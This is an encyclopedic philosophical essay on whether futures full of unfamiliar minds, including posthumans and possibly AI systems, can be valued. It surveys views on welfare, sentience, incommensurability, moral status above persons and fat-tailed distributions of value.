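# Can the value of a future of minds we cannot imagine be assessed?

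## What does the question ask?

The question is whether anyone now living can judge a future that contains unfamiliar minds to be good or bad, or better or worse than another. Unfamiliar minds are those whose kinds of experiences or concerns present humans cannot imagine. They may descend from humans or arise in some other way, and over a long enough future they may come to outnumber human minds. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements are possible and what standard they should use. The problem belongs to ethics and metaethics, and draws on work about consciousness, welfare, the comparison of values and the ethics of creating new beings. Most of that work is about humans and familiar animals.

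In one possible future, several billion humans live for a very long time in health and peace, with friendship, music, science and whatever else makes human lives go well. In another, descendants of humans have taken their place, and they differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees, a comparison used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By every outward sign these successors are thriving. They keep up enormous projects, guard them carefully and show no wish to live otherwise, but nobody today could say what the projects are for. Which future is better? Learning more about the successors may not help us answer, because the information we lack may mean nothing to us.

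### What "assess" can mean

Assessing the two futures may mean only ranking them, which is to say whether the successor future is better than the human one, worse, or equally good. Ranking does not require units, since, as Chang points out in her *Introduction* to a 1997 volume on incommensurability, one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Calling a single future good or bad is usually a ranking too, because it compares that future with a neutral point, such as a world with no minds.

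Measuring how much better one future is than another is more demanding than ranking them. If the empty world ranks lowest, the human future second and the successor future highest, that order does not determine whether the step from the human future to the successor future is larger than the step from the empty world to the human future.

The most demanding task is to give an expected value, which is the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one act would certainly secure the human future, while another would have a one-half chance of bringing about the successor future and a one-half chance of leading to the empty world. Let the empty world be worth 0 and the human future 10. If the successor future is worth 15, the gamble has an expected value of 7.5, which is less than the safe act's 10. If the successor future is worth 40, the gamble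 has an expected value of 20, which is more. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so someone who can only rank them cannot work out which act has the higher expected value. Calculating an expected value also requires a list of the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

A general "no" to the question may therefore be too strong. Someone might have no idea of a policy's expected value and still be sure that its best outcome is better than its worst. They might also be unable to rank the human future against the successor future, yet rank the successor future above an otherwise identical future in which half the successors are in agony.

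### How a mind can lie beyond imagination

The best-known discussion of a mind that humans cannot imagine is Nagel's (1974) *What is it like to be a bat?* It starts from the claim that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Nagel assumes that everyone grants bats experience, because they are mammals. But most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. They send out rapid high-frequency shrieks, and their brains match the echoes to the shrieks to detect the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel argues that this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat. Nagel also argues that he cannot imagine the bat's experience by adding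 to his own or taking parts away, because his imagination can draw only on human experience.

Nagel thinks humans can know something about a bat's inner life. From its behaviour and structure they can reasonably believe that it feels some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, though each of these has a specific character that no human can conceive. He says there is a similar gap between people, since he has no access to the character of experience in a person deaf and blind from birth. So where the only obstacle is that nobody can imagine the experience, an evaluator still knows roughly what kind of experience it is, and can rank a cave of bats in pain below a cave of bats at ease. It is harder to say whether an hour of a bat's pleasure is worth more or less than an hour of a human's, or whether any judge could know both lives well enough to compare them. The difficulties about informed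 judges and a common scale of welfare begin with these questions.

The obstacle is more serious if humans lack the concepts for what a mind cares about. They can at least apply "hunger" and "fear" to a bat. Nagel expects that some conscious life elsewhere in the universe cannot be described "even in the most general experiential terms available to us". He argues that this supposition makes sense by comparing it to a case in mathematics. Transfinite numbers, the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. Humans in that case would have lacked a concept they were able to acquire, but Nagel thinks there may be others that the structure of the human mind permanently rules out. If the successors' projects are worthwhile under a concept of that sort, the evaluator's list of good things is missing an entry, and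 she cannot supply it by studying the entries she has. This raises the question of whose standard should apply, and it is a problem for any theory that works from a list of goods. Nagel's subject, however, is the relation of mind to body. The existence of experiences humans cannot conceive does not by itself show that there are *goods* they cannot conceive, which would need a separate argument.

In both of these cases the evaluator knows, or at least supposes, that the mind exists. She may instead have no idea that such a mind is possible. Before anyone understood echolocation, a careful thinker listing the senses an animal might have would have left it out, and so would have given it no probability at all, not even a low one. Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for being unable to list the possible outcomes, as opposed to not knowing which listed outcome will occur. Unawareness is a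 problem for expected value because a weighted average covers only the outcomes that someone has included.

### The basic terms

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Chronic pain lowers a violinist's welfare even if it improves her playing and her audience enjoys the music more. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, unlike a car, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means. Most people would say that happiness has final value, but few would say that money does.

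Value monism is the view that there is only one basic kind of final value. For a hedonist that value is pleasure, so friendship and knowledge are valuable only so far as they contribute to pleasure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic kinds, which do not reduce to one another or to some higher value. A pluralist can hold that knowledge is worth having even where it makes nobody happier. To assess the successor future, a hedonist needs to find out only about the successors' pleasure, though that may be hard. A pluralist must ask which goods the successors' lives contain, and whether anyone has ever drawn up a full list of goods.

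Two things are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses the standard example of the side and diagonal of a square. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal is longer, but they could not state exactly how much longer because they did not recognise irrational numbers. Two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

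Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that they have made "incommensurability" cover "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised, applies "incommensurable" to pairs like the two careers and reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation of value holds.

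A value function is a rule that gives each possible future a number, with better futures getting higher numbers. A simple one adds up all the happiness a future contains. Any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so anyone who relies on a value function has already assumed that no two futures are incomparable. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings, or different beings, exist. For example, a theory that adds up welfare ranks ten billion people at a welfare level of 5 above one billion at a level of 40, while a theory that averages welfare ranks them the other way round.

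Chang's *Introduction* argues that one thing can be better than another only with respect to some value. Philosophy may be better than the game of pushpin for gaining understanding but worse for relaxing. Sometimes the chosen value does not apply to the things compared, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. So a person who ranks the human future against the successor future must say in what respect she ranks them, and "overall goodness" is an answer only if some one notion of goodness applies to both. Chang also sets aside the idea, which she traces to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, that evaluation across different conceptual schemes or ways of life is impossible. She is concerned with choices that people face within a single scheme. The successors may well have a different scheme, so results about lawyers and clarinettists do not automatically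 extend to them.

### Pluralism, relativism and moral uncertainty

Three people might all decline to say that the successor future is better, and their reasons might have almost nothing in common.

One is a pluralist, who thinks that both futures contain real goods but that these particular goods do not make either future better overall. Another is a relativist. Baghramian and Carter (2025), in *Relativism*, describe relativism roughly as the view that right and wrong, truth and falsity, and standards of reasoning are products of differing conventions and frameworks, and have authority only within the framework that produces them. The relativist can rank the two futures from the human standpoint, and perhaps differently from the successors', but he denies that either ranking binds the other side. The last is morally uncertain. She believes that some theory of value is correct and may well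 rank the two futures, but she does not know which theory it is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) address this predicament in *Moral Uncertainty*. Stockholm University's notice of the book, *How should we make decisions when we’re uncertain about what we ought, morally, to do?*, gives examples close to the present subject: how to weigh the interests of animals against those of humans, and how to think about bringing new people into existence.

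A proof that hedonism is true would at least tell the uncertain person which theory to apply. It would show the pluralist that she was wrong about value. The relativist would ask whose standards of proof it met. The positions can overlap, since a person may be unsure whether pluralism is true.

Writers most often confuse pluralism with relativism, but the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished them. "I am not a relativist," Berlin (1998) writes in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, and he denies that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, writes that pluralism, unlike relativism, sets rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can therefore judge one of the successors' projects worthless if, for instance, it consists of causing pain for its own sake.

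Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) quotes Berlin as saying that the values he can pursue while keeping his "human semblance" are finite in number, perhaps 74, or 122, or 26. This limit applies to human values, so it leaves open whether there are other values that only a being without a human character could pursue, and whether Berlin's confidence about kindness and camps would apply to those values.

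### The case on each side

The case that nobody can assess such a future starts from the source of human value judgements, which is acquaintance with human lives and the lives of some familiar animals. Imagination recombines that material, and it already fails with the bat, a fellow mammal. With the successors, the concepts may fail as well. An evaluator who goes down her list of goods may then find the successor future nearly empty only because her list is a human one. She cannot correct for the error, because she does not know which goods are missing or how much they weigh, and she cannot take an expected value over kinds of mind that she has failed to list. She can report only how closely the future resembles the present, which does not tell us how good it would be. Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, reaches a similar conclusion about posthumans, technologically altered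 or created descendants of humans who are no longer human: assessing the ethical desirability of their future is "close to impossible". *Humanism vs. Transhumanism Debate* (2012), the text of a London talk, adds that people who might create posthumans cannot simply ignore such lives, since they would share responsibility for them.

The first argument that such a future can be assessed is that an evaluator need not imagine a life from the inside to judge it. Nagel asks his readers to consider Martians who cannot conceive of human experience, and he says that they would be wrong to conclude that humans have no precise inner life. If those Martians had the concept of pain, they could correctly judge that a human future full of torture is worse than the same future without it, even with no idea of how a toothache feels. Humans can reason about the successors in the same way, at least where the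 concept of pain applies to them. Such rankings need no units. An evaluator who cannot see how two futures compare may simply know too little about them, so her failure does not show that they are incomparable. Chang concludes that there is "almost certainly no easy argument for incomparability", even between familiar options. The sceptic who objects that a human list would undervalue the successors also assumes that their future has a value. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, goes further and argues that some posthuman modes of being would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman.

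## What would make an unfamiliar mind matter?

If Bostrom is right that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile, those lives must be able to go well or badly for whoever lives them, and it must matter how they go. Philosophers disagree about what a mind needs for either condition to hold. Four imaginary minds illustrate the disagreement.

The basker feels intense pleasure for centuries, makes no plans and has no concept of a future. The planner runs engineering projects that take thousands of years, corrects its mistakes and keeps its agreements with other planners, but it is not conscious. The merging mind has experiences, aims and pleasures, but it sometimes joins other minds in a single stream of thought, which later splits into new minds that do not match the old ones. The neutral mind is conscious and spends its life reaching and refining certain states of awareness. It values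 these states above everything else, although they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and it feels no pleasure on reaching them and no distress on losing them.

### What theories of welfare imply

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering affect welfare. Desire theorists hold that a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* explains that, on this view, fulfilling a desire counts regardless of how the person feels. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them.

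| Mind | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basker | Very high welfare | Low, unless enjoying a state includes wanting it | Pleasure, if it is on the list, and little else |
| Planner | None | High, if its goals count as desires | Knowledge and achievement, unless these require experience |
| Merging mind | There is pleasure, but it is unclear whose | Unclear, since a desire may outlast the mind that formed it | Closeness to others, but perhaps no independence |
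| Neutral mind | None | High | Low, unless its prized states are on the list |

The theories disagree most sharply about the planner. A hedonist would find no welfare in a galaxy of planners, however successful they were. A desire theorist who treats the planner's goals as desires could rank the same galaxy among the best possible futures for its inhabitants. If planners outnumbered every other kind of mind, the choice between these theories could determine how we judge the whole future.

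That gap narrows if desire theorists count only "genuine" desires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many do, because otherwise they would have to say that satisfying certain compulsions makes a person better off. If a desire is genuine only when it has some link to experience, the planner has no genuine desires, and the desire theorist agrees with the hedonist.

Hedonism puts the neutral mind at the same level as the planner, even though the neutral mind has an inner life. If someone permanently destroyed its capacity for the states it prizes, a hedonist would have to say that it had lost nothing. Some hedonists would answer that prizing an experience for how it feels is a way of taking pleasure in it. On that account the neutral mind does enjoy its states, but pleasure becomes hard to distinguish from a satisfied desire. Objective-list theorists again face the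 problem that the human list may lack exactly what the neutral mind achieves.

Merging minds are awkward for all three theories because welfare has to belong to someone. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* considers enhanced beings who become continuous with other minds and think collectively, a condition it describes as impossible to comprehend. Suppose a mind that badly wants to finish a symphony merges with another, and the merged mind drops the symphony without regret. It is unclear whether the original mind's desire has gone unfulfilled or the same mind has changed what it wants. A hedonist can still total the pleasure without knowing whose it is, but applying a theory of population also requires knowing how many minds there are.

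### Is consciousness required?

According to Mogensen's *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being is a moral patient if and only if it has welfare, and that it has welfare if and only if it is sentient. Sentience here is the capacity for conscious experience, though some writers reserve the word for the capacity to feel pleasure, pain and the like. The view that moral status depends on sentience is called sentientism. On this view the planner has no moral status, and on the narrower definition of sentience, neither does the neutral mind.

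Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, rejects sentientism but gives a fair account of its appeal. A person in pain seems able to tell that the pain is bad just by attending to it, without any ethical theory. Few other moral judgements seem so secure. Most ancient Greeks, for example, apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery. Kammerer also notes that people care a great deal about whether a surgical patient will feel the operation, but worry little about any unconscious counterpart of pain that remains in the brain under anaesthesia. A sentientist can say that the planner's setbacks are like those events in the anaesthetised brain.

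This argument gives less support for protecting the neutral mind. A sentientist who wants to protect it must hold that experience matters even when it feels neither good nor bad, and the obvious badness of pain is no evidence for that.

Desire theories also challenge sentientism. Singer himself once held such a theory, and Mogensen observes that it is far from obvious that a being must be conscious to have satisfied desires. Levy (2020) argues in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* that mental states that may have no felt character can provide much of the basis for moral standing.

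Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply similar reasoning to artificial systems. They first ask whether such systems have mental states, since every major theory makes welfare depend partly on a being's mental life. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, reports their conclusion that large language models currently seem to lack consciousness but have wellbeing on both desire and objective-list theories. Veit replies that welfare should still require consciousness, or more exactly sentience. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* objects instead that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory do not imply that any current system has welfare.

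Researchers have not settled whether artificial systems are conscious or could be soon. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reports that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility of sentient AI in the near future. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) cites philosophers who believe current or near-future systems have welfare and others who doubt it.

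The planner is stipulated to feel nothing, so that factual question does not arise. Philosophers can still disagree about whether it has welfare. One applies a desire theory and concludes that the planner has welfare because its desires are satisfied. Another is certain that a being that feels nothing has no welfare, and concludes that desire theories need an extra condition about experience. Neither has given the other a reason to change their mind, unless that certainty can be tested independently.

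Kammerer assumes that materialism is true, meaning that minds consist entirely of ordinary material processes. Conscious experience does not seem like any such process when people attend to it. A materialist can conclude that consciousness only seems to exist, a position called strong illusionism. In that case nothing is sentient, so sentience cannot be what gives anyone moral status. Alternatively, a materialist can identify consciousness with some brain process, such as the broadcasting of information across the brain, and accept that introspection partly misrepresents that process.

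Kammerer argues that this more moderate position makes it indeterminate whether some creatures are conscious. On this view, "consciousness" refers to whatever process best matches human introspective reports. Other creatures will have processes that resemble the human one in some respects and differ in others, and nothing settles how much resemblance is enough. Even a complete description of such a creature's brain would not tell us whether it is conscious, because that depends on a decision about how to use the word. Kammerer thinks moral status cannot depend on such a decision.

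His examples are mostly animals, which share a long evolutionary history with humans. The problem should be worse for an unfamiliar mind without that history, since it may match the human process in fewer respects. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the basker feels pleasure, though the description of it assumes there is.

Kammerer also argues that if introspection misrepresents what pain is, people have less reason to trust it about whether pain is bad. Their confidence that pain is bad comes from introspection, which seems to reveal this directly. Kammerer allows that the argument may only reduce this confidence to the level of other moral judgements, so it does not show that pain is harmless. But it weakens the case for excluding the planner, which relied on the idea that we can be surer that experience matters than that anything else does.

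Both arguments depend on materialism, and Kammerer accepts that someone who thinks consciousness is irreducible can resist them. Such a person can say that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, and that introspection shows experience as it really is. A materialist could instead accept that moral status is sometimes indeterminate, though this would make some moral decisions arbitrary. Leonard Dung has defended sentientism against Kammerer, who replies in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Kammerer advises against looking for a replacement for sentience that would again sort all creatures into two classes.

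### Where human concepts may not apply

In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed describing the structure of what he called the space of possible minds. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought this space has many discontinuities. He also rejected a simple division between things with minds and things without, and hoped researchers would study how systems resemble and differ from one another. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) includes in this space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence people might build.

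If Sloman is right, a concept that works well for humans may only partly apply to other minds. When a human wants something, she usually pursues it, feels drawn to it and is disappointed if she fails. The planner pursues things without feeling drawn to them, and the neutral mind pursues and prizes things without being disappointed when it fails. Under the human concept of wanting, the question of whether they *really* want anything may have no yes-or-no answer.

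*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) examines what happens to the concept of consciousness in such cases. It considers a conversational language model of the kind available in early 2024, which has no body and shares no physical world with the people it talks to. An operator could pause the model for any length of time between two tokens, the small pieces of text it produces, without affecting the output, whereas nobody could pause a mouse running from a cat. If such a system were conscious and enjoyed something, it might therefore be unclear how long the enjoyment lasted. Shanahan does not conclude that its experience would have to be a series of isolated flashes. Each step of the computation draws on the conversation so far and predicts what comes next, so nothing in the design rules out some awareness of past and future.

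Shanahan also imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society, but which is so inscrutable that people cannot even conceive of a way to be with it in a shared world. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that the word "conscious" gets its use from human beings living together in a shared world, and that it does not apply to something nobody could come to know. He therefore rejects the idea that the entity might or might not be conscious in some hidden way that nobody could ever discover. On a diagram of human-likeness against capacity for consciousness, he leaves the region for highly conscious but utterly alien minds empty and calls it "the void of inscrutability". If the inscrutable entity belongs on the diagram at all, he puts it beside a brick. He says that the diagram is a rhetorical device and would not survive close philosophical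 scrutiny.

This puts Shanahan at odds with Nagel, who believed that human concepts cannot capture some facts about experience. Nagel's Martians are a difficulty for Shanahan. If they found no way to engage with human beings, then by his reasoning they would class humanity with the brick, and humans have good reason to think that this would leave something out. Shanahan would probably call this a return to the idea of a hidden inner realm, which he thinks philosophy should help people give up. He hopes that people who encountered exotic beings would come to agree on how to speak of them and treat them after living with them and learning how they work. People assessing the far future cannot live with its inhabitants, so they cannot settle the matter this way.

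### Could some minds have higher status than persons?

Philosophers usually say that ordinary adult humans have "full moral status", and most explain it by some mental capacity. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) surveys the proposals, which include self-awareness, taking part in communal relationships, and the capacities to will, to plan for the future and to care. These criteria can reverse the hedonist's ranking of the four minds. The planner does well on planning and perhaps on will, while the basker does badly on both. A philosopher who combined hedonism about welfare with a planning criterion for status would have to say that the planner has full moral status but no welfare to protect.

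The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that no moral status is higher than a person's. Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan understands a person as a being who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for its own conduct. Buchanan treats this capacity as a threshold. Once a being has it, reasoning better adds nothing to its status, which is why a brilliant human has no greater moral status than an average one. A posthuman that far surpassed every human at reasoning would be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else. Buchanan admits that a higher threshold might exist even though nobody can imagine it, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes one.

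Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* assumes that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features should count for more unless there is some special explanation. It follows that people count for more than other animals, and that beings could exist who count for more than people. Kagan finds this second possibility humbling but acceptable. His opponents, whom he calls unitarians, think that the same pain or benefit matters equally whoever has it.

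Kagan's argument uncomfortably implies that ordinary adults differ slightly in moral status because they differ in mental capacity. He thinks the differences may be small enough to ignore. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he prefers a "limited hierarchy", which groups beings into a few levels.

A distinction Agar takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas shows how humans could have equal status even if a higher status is possible. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity changes status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements do not change it, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that puts students of varying ability in its intermediate class and moves up only the much stronger ones. Human equality is consistent with either kind of threshold, since no human is far enough above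 the rest to test which is correct. Buchanan's appeal to human equality therefore does not rule out a higher status. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that "post-persons", beings of higher status than persons, could exist.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains what a higher moral status would involve. Most people believe it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others, but few think this holds no matter how many would be saved. Suppose the killing becomes permissible when it is the only way to save about a thousand people from being murdered. McMahan imagines post-persons who surpass humans mentally by more than humans surpass the cleverest animals, live much longer and can have much higher welfare. He finds it plausible that killing one human might be permissible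 to save only 900 post-persons, while killing one post-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

The extra lifespan and welfare complicate the example. A unitarian could accept McMahan's numbers because a post-person has more to lose by dying, and still deny that its interests count for more than equal human interests. In a clearer test, the post-person and the human would have the same amount to lose.

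McMahan agrees with Buchanan that merely strengthening human capacities would probably not raise anyone's status. But he thinks enough strengthening might produce capacities of a new kind, just as self-consciousness emerged in creatures whose ancestors lacked it. One of his examples is a being that could directly experience another's mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view. This ability might equip it for moral action better than empathy does. He says the view that a single threshold happens to place humans at the top "seems too congenial to be true", though he concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

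Agar answers Buchanan's demand for a description of a higher moral status by arguing that humans shouldn't be expected to be able to give one. If a form of reasoning qualifies a being for higher status, anyone who truly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. Humans could better learn of such a status by deferring to sincere and much more intelligent beings, as a weak mathematics student accepts that 0.99 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians say so. This would explain the lack of a description equally well if there were no higher statuses, so Agar uses a separate inductive argument to argue that they are probable. He also thinks it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over human needs and nobody is obliged to bring such needs into existence. Douglas disagrees, arguing that the harms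 could be compensated or outweighed.

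## Does most possible value lie beyond human experience?

Agar replied to Buchanan that humans could not describe a moral status above their own, because anyone who understood it would already have it. Bostrom similarly claims that some of the best lives physics permits may contain goods no human can picture. Their absence from human lists of goods would then be no evidence against them. If those goods are also far greater than familiar ones, the value of the long-run future depends mainly on things that nobody now alive can assess.

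### The argument from a larger space

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to human beings are a tiny part of what is physically possible.
2. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies and relationships.
3. Nothing suggests that human minds are any freer of biological limits than the minds of other animals.
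4. So humans may be unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would think and care about.
5. It is not far-fetched to suppose that some ways of living outside the human range are extremely valuable.
6. So there is a serious possibility that something very precious lies outside the human sphere, and this is a reason to develop the means to go and find out.

Value first comes into the argument at step 5, so someone could accept every earlier step and still think that the non-human part of the space is worthless. Bostrom supports step 5 by asking what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they had stayed healthy until today. Perhaps they would have grown grumpy and talked only of their youth, but they might have reached a maturity that people now can barely imagine. Bostrom says that nobody can rule this out. But something can be possible and still very unlikely, like winning a lottery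 with a single ticket, so he needs something more to show that the possibility is serious.

Bostrom describes a milder ignorance than the kind Nagel had in mind, because he does not assume that posthumans would have concepts no human language could express. He compares it to being unable to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. A mathematician can prove theorems about such a sphere without picturing it, and humans might likewise learn a good deal about posthuman goods from descriptions.

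In his 2008 paper, Bostrom argues that some posthuman modes of being would be very good. A mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life. It is posthuman if it includes health, intellect or emotional capacity far beyond what any present human could attain without new technology. He grants that other posthuman modes would be wretched, as some human ones are.

Bostrom bases part of his case on musically or intellectually gifted people, who seem at least as eager as others to develop their gifts further. He guesses that this would hold even in solitary confinement, where no fame or money could follow. If gains in capacity are worth having for their own sake up to the human maximum, it would be strange for them to become worthless just beyond it. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and that the gifted may be the people who wanted the skill most to begin with.

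Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably holds very valuable resources. Bostrom sees the size and diversity of the space of posthuman lives as a similar reason to think it likely contains some very great values.

The claim that most possible value lies beyond human experience is much stronger than the claim that some does. There might be a thousand goods that humans cannot experience, each worth about as much as a pleasant smell. Most *kinds* of good would then lie beyond human experience, but the best lives would still be human ones. To establish the stronger claim, one would need a common measure for familiar and unfamiliar goods and some idea of how much of each could exist.

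### What Moore allows

In *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore accepts that the best conceivable state of things may consist entirely of qualities we cannot even imagine. His reason is the principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole is neither equal nor proportional to the sum of the values of its parts. For example, the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have little value in someone who was not aware of any notes, yet it is an essential part of a very valuable experience. By the same principle, a whole that leaves out some goods may be better than one that includes them all, so Moore infers that the best whole may leave out every good that humans know.

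He then says that nobody has a right to assert that this is actually so. To compare the value of two things, he says, we must have both "before our minds". Nobody can therefore claim or deny that something unimaginable is better than the best things we can imagine, which in his view are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty.

Moore's rule is compatible with Bostrom's "serious possibility" but forbids any claim about "most". It seems too strict about indirect evidence, though. Bostrom points out that a young child cannot understand romantic love or why adults make so much fuss about it. Under Moore's rule, the child cannot claim that love is better than sweets. Yet if the child notices that nearly every adult prizes love far more, including those who remember sweets fondly, that is surely some evidence. No one has experienced posthuman goods and reported back, so an argument that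 they hold most possible value has to rely on general facts about how value varies.

### The fat-tail argument

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make an argument of this sort in *No Easy Eutopia*, which asks how easily humanity could reach a future with most of the value it might have had. They define amounts of value using gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future.

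Some of the shortfall they describe is a matter of size. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Ordinary happy humans could in principle make up that difference by settling the other galaxies. Unfamiliar minds become relevant because of a further claim, that value *per unit of resources* is probably fat-tailed.

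In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are common enough and extreme enough to dwarf typical ones. Wealth is distributed this way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill add city sizes and citations of scientific papers. Height is not, since no adult is five times as tall as the average. Suppose there are a million ways of using the same resources, and the share of them worth at least *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* from 1 upwards. Half are worth less than 2, about one in a thousand is worth 1,000 or more, and the best is worth something like a million. Only about two of the million are worth at least half as much as the best. A civilisation that settled for the median use would get about two millionths of the attainable value, whereas it would get half if values ran evenly from 0 to 1.

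Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good experience might get in minds more complex and interconnected than human ones, but they do not try to say what the best use would be. It might be an arrangement the size of a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer as small as a sugar cube.

The argument becomes stronger when combined with Bostrom's. Suppose that a thousand of the million possible modes of being are human, and that value has no tendency to favour them. The chance that the best mode is human is then one in a thousand, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the shape determines how much humans would miss. If values ran evenly from 0 to 1, the best human mode would be worth about 0.999 on average, so non-human modes could add almost nothing. With the fat tail, the best mode overall would typically be about a thousand times as good as the best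 human one. If the space of modes is large and the distribution has a fat tail, most possible value could therefore lie beyond human experience, at least where a future can repeat its best use of resources many times.

There is little evidence for the fat tail. Wealth and citations accumulate partly because having some makes it easier to get more. Money earns interest, and scientists read the papers that other scientists cite. Nobody has shown that the value of experiences arises in this way.

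Moorhouse and MacAskill also rely on testimony. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness his epilepsy brought him were worth ten years of a person's life, or perhaps all of it. If "a few seconds" means five, then taken literally, each was worth about sixty million ordinary seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating. A seizure might also distort a person's judgement of how good it feels.

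They also cite a preliminary survey in which people compared their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. The illustration above fits this result, because under that distribution the top value is at least twice the runner-up half of the time. But the distribution is so extreme that its average is infinite, and it seems more likely that people who say "three times as intense" often just mean "much more intense". Intense experiences also aren't always valuable, since the pain of a kidney stone is intense but bad. And all of this evidence comes from humans, so it doesn't show whether other minds could have more intense experiences.

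Moorhouse and MacAskill's fallback argument is that being unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed is enough to make one's expectations fat-tailed. Someone who gives the distribution in the illustration only a one-in-ten chance should still expect that, on average, at least one use in 10,000 is worth 1,000 or more. The mathematics is sound, but the tail now partly reflects the evaluator's ignorance. That uncertainty is a good reason not to assume that familiar uses of resources are nearly the best, but it gives little support to the claim that they are far from it.

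The argument also requires value to keep growing. If total value has a ceiling, a vast future full of familiar goods might come close to it, leaving little for unfamiliar goods to add. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, with a ceiling, a large enough future can make up for using resources inefficiently. They reply that if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Even a flattening curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the value humanity adds would still grow nearly in proportion to the resources it uses. This reply doesn't work if the ceiling applies only to humanity's own contribution, but they think such theories have other serious problems.

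### Does value favour human lives?

The calculation with a thousand human modes depends on the assumption that value is no more concentrated in those modes than in others. The size of a space cannot justify that assumption. The number of possible 500-page strings of letters is immense, but almost all of them are gibberish, so the size of the collection is no reason to expect an unread volume to be good. The valley story hides this difficulty because the sage reports seeing lakes and forests, which the tribe already knows to be useful. Nobody has yet seen the rest of the space of possible lives. Bostrom's point about gifted musicians gives a glimpse of the nearest part, but the goods it reveals are better music and deeper understanding, which are recognisable extensions of human goods.

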